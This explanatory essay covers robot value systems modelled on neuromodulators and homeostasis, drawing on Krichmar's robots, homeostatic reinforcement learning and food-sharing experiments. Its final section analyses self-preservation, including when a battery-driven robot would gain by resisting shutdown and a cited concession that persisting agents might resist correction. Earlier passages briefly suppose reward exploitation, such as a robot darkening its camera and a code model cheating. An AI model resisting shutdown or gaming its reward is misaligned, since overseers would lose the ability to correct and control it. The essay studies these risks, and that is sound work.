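In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that neuromodulators correspond to the quantities that control reinforcement learning, so a brain with several neuromodulators could still pursue one kind of reward.

| Neuromodulator | Main role according to Krichmar and Hwu | Role in Doya's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward | The temporal-difference error, δ |
| Serotonin | Avoiding harm, impulsiveness | The discount factor, γ |
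| Noradrenaline | Unexpected events | How randomly the agent chooses actions |
| Acetylcholine | Attention to what matters | The learning rate |

Some of the evidence fits Doya's scheme. Patience is close to what a discount factor measures, since an agent with a high γ will wait longer for a reward. *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty* models how cells that release acetylcholine adjust the learning rate when outcomes are uncertain. But a discount factor does not explain why a flash of light should trigger a serotonin response that makes a robot go to the wall. Krichmar also notes in his 2013 paper that nobody had yet put Doya's whole scheme into a working robot. The biology of serotonin remains unsettled. He mentions another theory, in which bursts of serotonin signal errors in predicting punishment, but researchers have struggled to find evidence for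 it.

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether a single number can capture everything an agent should care about. David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximizing one reward in a rich environment could produce most abilities that people associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some aspects of intelligence need several separate rewards, and that relying on one creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behavior.

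Combining benefit and harm into one total loses information, which supports part of Vamplew's case. If an event brings 5 points of benefit and 5 of harm, the total is 0, the same as for an event that doesn't matter. A robot that receives only the total has no reason to pay attention to the first event, although it may be more important than anything else nearby. CARL, which had separate signals for good and bad, attended strongly to both its red and its green panels and ignored the neutral ones. Separate signals also help when priorities change. An agent that forecasts benefit and harm separately can give harm more weight immediately, whereas one that has learned only their total must learn again.

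Tracking good and bad outcomes separately can help even an agent that has only one kind of reward. In *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, Jaskir and Frank model two opposing brain pathways, one that emphasizes an action's past successes and one that emphasizes its failures. Dopamine strengthens whichever pathway suits the current environment. This avoids the trouble traditional reinforcement-learning models have balancing new actions against ones that have worked when rewards are rare.

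These arguments concern what the agent should track internally. They don't rule out a single score that ranks its behavior correctly, and an agent with several signals must still choose one action at a time. The open-field robot chose the behavior whose neuron was most active, provided that activity exceeded a threshold. Krichmar's design therefore also has to balance caution against curiosity, but the balance depends on the robot's recent history rather than on a fixed set of weights.

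### Choosing what counts as good

The designer of a value system still has to specify what matters, which is the problem that makes reward engineering hard. Krichmar decided that light was dangerous and that objects were worth a risk, just as the builders of Darwin VII decided which taste was good. If he had forgotten to include a danger, such as a staircase, the robot's serotonin neuron would not have responded to it. Likewise, a value system for the code-writing model could have discouraged cheating only if someone had built a signal that detected cheating.

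The open-field robot detected light by checking whether the average brightness of its camera image was above 50%. It did not exploit this test, but it had no way to learn to do so. If it could have learned to keep its serotonin low, it might have discovered that pressing its camera against a dark wall worked as well as leaving the light. A robot that succeeded in maximizing good value, as Krichmar and Hwu want, could fail in the same way as an agent trained on a reward.

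The designer also has to specify more when there are several value signals. For the open-field robot, Krichmar had to choose which events excited which chemical and how strongly, the starting levels, and how quickly each level returned to normal. But he could also change one of these and see what it did. Tripling serotonin's time constant made the robot more timid, an effect that is easier to understand than those of most changes to a trained neural network.

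Krichmar told Conduct Science that his group tries to limit its biases by matching the robots' signals and behavior to what researchers have observed in animals. This gives the designer a starting point and makes sense when the purpose is to understand a rodent's brain, but it helps less when a robot has to be useful to people. A mouse has good reason to avoid bright open spaces, but a household robot shouldn't retreat to the wall when someone turns on a light, so its designer would have to choose different values.

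## Whether a robot can have goals of its own without bodily needs

In the Morris water maze, a rat swims through cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. Rats swim well but dislike it, so after a few days of practice the rat heads straight for the platform. Krichmar and his colleagues at Edelman's institute built a dry version for a robot called Darwin X. The robot had to find a patch of floor that its camera could not distinguish from the rest but that a light sensor on its underside could detect. It learned where the patch was and planned routes to it. Krichmar told Conduct Science that in a video of the robot "it looks like the robot really has a goal in mind".

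In one sense, Darwin X had a goal of its own because, like a toddler who drags a chair to a shelf, it chose movements for where they led. But a rat in a water maze gets out of the water when it finds the platform, whereas Darwin X would have been no worse off if it had never found the hidden patch. A goal can be a robot's own in the weak sense that the robot represents and pursues it, or in the stronger sense that the robot has something to lose if it fails.

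Krichmar admits that his robots lack the stronger kind. In the same interview, from about 2018, he said that an animal's values are real because they affect its body, while a robot's value is "not real to the robot". He had not solved this problem and didn't think anyone else had. Krichmar and Hwu still called it unsolved in 2022. They write that an artificial value system without real pain, hunger, thirst and fatigue doesn't signal how urgent a need is, so it has less power to shape behavior. The open-field robot, for example, went to its docking station after a flash of light, but never because its battery was low.

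### Charge, heat and damage

Krichmar and Hwu suggest the simplest remedy, which is to make the robot's hunger depend on its battery level. They think faster-charging batteries or better solar cells might make this practical. In the interview, Krichmar was less satisfied with the idea because hunger is only one of many cues that affect an animal's physical well-being. He also thought real drives would reduce the designer's bias, presumably because the designer would have less freedom to decide what the robot values.

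In *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems*, Chiba and Krichmar (2020) propose that machines monitor their own condition as the nervous system monitors the body. Homeostasis keeps an internal condition near a target level, or set point. Allostasis predicts what the body will need and can move the set point. For example, a person under prolonged stress may produce less thyroid hormone, which saves energy but somewhat impairs short-term memory. Chiba and Krichmar think value systems help maintain both homeostasis and allostasis. Their examples for machines include seeking an energy source, saving power when idle, and shutting down a computer that gets too hot.

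Self-regulation requires little, and it can occur without a goal. The overheating computer has something like a need, because it has a limit and acts to protect itself, but it doesn't learn what makes it hot or plan to avoid it. Darwin X did have a goal, though no need lay behind it.

Krichmar also cites a six-legged robot that Cully and his colleagues built. Its controller stored many possible gaits. When a leg was damaged, the robot detected that it was performing worse, compared other ways of moving, and chose the one most likely to work. The damage was real, unlike the "harm" that a colored panel did to CARL. But the designers had decided what counted as good performance, and a broken leg mattered only because it made the robot perform worse by their standard.

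Lola Cañamero's group tied needs more closely to behavior. In *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017) put a wheeled robot in an arena two meters square, where it had to regulate its energy, health and temperature. Its energy fell by one unit a second from a maximum of 100, and it could recharge by coming within two centimeters of a pink ball. Touching things lowered its health, and blue balls restored it. Its temperature rose with the speed of its wheels. If any of the three reached a fatal limit, the robot "died" and the run ended.

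Simulated hormones rose as these conditions got worse and changed how strongly the robot responded to each kind of ball. Another hormone rose with the robot's overall need and made it less likely to avoid obstacles, so a robot in great need would push things aside to reach a ball, though nobody had programmed it to push. The full version also became more sensitive to any hormone that stayed high, which let identical robots develop different habits in different surroundings. Krichmar and Hwu report that the robots needed this extra mechanism to stay comfortable as their environments became more complex.

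Krichmar and Hwu link one of the hormones to the robot's battery level, but Lones and colleagues make clear that this battery was simulated. The pink balls held no electricity, and the "climate" that affected temperature was a number the experimenters set. Wheel speed and physical contact were real, but the harm they caused was simulated. The designers chose the ideal levels, the fatal limits and what counted as food, and the robot found its own ways of meeting the resulting needs.

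### Reward as the reduction of a need

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a form of reinforcement learning in which reward comes from the agent's internal state. The agent has a set point and a drive, which measures how far it is from that set point. Anything that reduces the drive is rewarding:

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

- r is the reward.
- Dₜ is the drive before an event, and Dₜ₊₁ is the drive after it.
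- β (beta) is a constant that scales the reward.

Suppose a robot's set point is a battery charge of 80%, its drive is the square of its distance from 80, and β is 0.01. These numbers are invented. Adding ten percentage points of charge then has a different value depending on where the robot starts:

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 3,600 | 2,500 | +11 |
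| 60% | 70% | 400 | 100 | +3 |
| 80% | 90% | 0 | 100 | −1 |

The same charge gives the depleted robot almost four times the reward it gives the robot at 60%, and a robot already at its set point loses reward by taking more. This supplies the urgency that Krichmar and Hwu find missing, but it depends on how sharply the designer makes the drive grow. If the drive were just the distance from the 80% set point, the depleted robot and the one at 60% would get equal rewards.

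An agent that maximizes these rewards over time also minimizes its total distance from the set point, as long as later rewards and deviations count for less than earlier ones. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. In one simulation, an animal learned to shiver when it heard a bell that predicted cold, before the cold arrived. A robot might likewise charge its battery past the set point before a long trip. This is closer to the example of the toddler's chair than anything Darwin VII did, because the action makes sense only given what comes later.

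A real battery also limits what the designer can choose, whereas Darwin VII's tastes were arbitrary. If the designer makes an empty battery the set point, the robot stops running. The robot therefore needs charge whatever the designer prefers, which is the best reason to call the resulting goal the robot's own.

The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes bodily needs from curiosity. A novelty bonus stops motivating a robot once nothing is new, whereas a falling battery charge continues to affect its behavior. The comparison with animals is imperfect, though, because a starved animal dies, while a robot with an empty battery can resume its work after someone plugs it in.

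### Needs and helpfulness

A robot that looks after itself won't necessarily look after others. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using simulated agents that learned from homeostatic rewards. In the simplest task, the Possessor could either eat or pass food to a Partner that had no other way to get it. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low at each step. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

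The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also observe the Partner's energy. For a third, they added half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, so that the Partner's hunger counted as partly its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth could observe the Partner's energy and had this coupling too.

The Possessor rarely passed food when it responded only to its own energy, and observing the Partner's energy made little difference. With the coupling, it learned to share and both agents lasted much longer. With both the coupling and the ability to observe the Partner's energy, it shared more selectively, passing food more often when the Partner was low on energy.

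The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a short track. In one test on the track, the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy directly. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, and used this to infer the Partner's energy from the Partner's outward "expression". Runs lasted about 340 steps on average with inference alone, about 2,150 with the coupling alone, and about 2,800 with both.

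The Partner's failure also ended the Possessor's run, but the reward formula didn't penalize this. In a third environment, an open field, either agent could have an accident and need the other to bring it food. Each could benefit from a helpful partner, yet agents without the coupling didn't learn to help. The concern for others came from a term that the researchers added, with a weight they chose. The experiment gives no reason to expect needs alone to produce kindness, though these agents were very simple, and more capable ones might find that cooperation benefits them.

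### Goals that belong to the user

Krichmar's Toyota robot had no simulated needs in the experiment where it guessed what a person wanted. Zou, Kolouri and colleagues explain in *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains* (2019) how an earlier version of the model made its guesses. That version looked at pairs of handwritten digits instead of objects in a room. The goal at any given time was to pick out the even, odd, low or high digit, and the model had to discover which.

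The model had four acetylcholine units, one for each possible goal, and each started at 1. It chose goals at random but favored those with higher levels. A correct answer multiplied the chosen unit's level by 1.04, and a wrong one multiplied it by 0.99. A single noradrenaline unit started at 0.25, rose by 2% after each wrong answer and fell by 3% after each correct one. If the noradrenaline level passed a threshold, all the units returned to their starting levels and the search began again. By these figures, it takes roughly 50 wrong answers in a row from the starting level to trigger a reset.

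The main goal changed about every 400 trials. When it applied 99% of the time, the model both identified it and picked the right digit in 67% of trials, compared with about a quarter for random guessing. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong goal. When the main goal applied only 70% of the time, the model got both the goal and the digit right in 37% of trials.

The robot version served the user's goals in the same way and had nothing to gain or lose from whether the person wanted to eat or read. It would have looked for an apple just as readily if its battery had been almost empty.

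Some AI researchers would see this as a strength. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no purpose except to realize human values and "no innate desire to protect itself". Russell adds that it should start uncertain about those values and learn about them from people's choices. The Toyota robot roughly fits this description, although its designers limited the person to four possible goals and its model learned from whether each guess was correct.

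Sarma and Hay suggest that a machine could start with the emotional drives that mammals share, such as attachment and playfulness, as a first approximation of what people value, and then refine it by observing people. They use mammalian values mainly to help the machine understand people, whereas Krichmar wants innate values to serve the robot's own well-being.

### Human control over a robot with needs

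The Conduct Science interviewer asked Krichmar about Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event known as the singularity. Krichmar said he didn't believe in it. He thought it was a mistake to compare computers and brains by computing power, because the brain works differently and depends on a body. He also asked why anyone would want to make a system that was smarter than humans and got bored with them. He said engineers control what they make and have a duty to make it safe. He would not want to work around a machine he didn't fully control.

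His own examples make the engineers' control look less secure. The robot dog that he and Hwu cite for its intrinsic motivation avoided situations in which it could learn nothing, a behavior much like boredom. They also report that CARL's strong attention to important colors emerged unexpectedly. Neither result was dangerous, but both show that designers who set a robot's values may not foresee or want everything that follows from them.

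Krichmar's position implies, though he does not say so, that real survival needs would make robots even harder to control. Chiba and Krichmar intend their principles partly for systems that require self-preservation, and a robot that learns to preserve itself may learn that people sometimes get in the way. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go beyond hunger and suggest that sensing pain and pleasure could be a basis for artificial emotions. They also list how to design robots guaranteed to be safe as an open question.

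In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue for machines that can be damaged and die. They expect such machines to be cautious about irreversible actions and to protect others whose help they need. They concede that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". But they think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some human priorities.

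The first reply compares two risks without removing either. The second reply depends on the machine continuing to need people, and a machine that can charge and repair itself needs them less. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing experiment in support, but its agents helped only after the researchers had coupled their drives. Caution about irreversible actions could also increase the risk if the machine treats its own shutdown as one of them.

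How strongly a robot would resist being switched off depends on the details of its reward. Suppose that switching off the robot in the battery example simply ends its rewards. At 80% charge, staying on means losing some charge and later regaining it. Because the loss comes first, it counts for slightly more, so the robot has nothing to gain by resisting. At 20%, being switched off would deprive it of up to 36 points it could still earn by charging. If the designer also penalized charge lost while the robot was off, the robot could have a reason to resist even at 80%.

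Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a different drive, in which an agent tries to keep as many future options open as it can. Such an agent would have a reason to resist being switched off whatever its battery level, because being off would leave it with no options.

This matters less for some of the robots Krichmar has in mind. He told Conduct Science that machines exploring space or the deep sea will need to monitor their health and perhaps repair themselves, because nobody will be close enough to do it. These robots must preserve themselves to do their job, and few people are nearby for them to harm. He also expects robots to help in health care, where a person may need to stop one immediately. A designer could still give a care robot a real need for charge, but would have to make sure it never gained anything by staying on when someone wanted it off.
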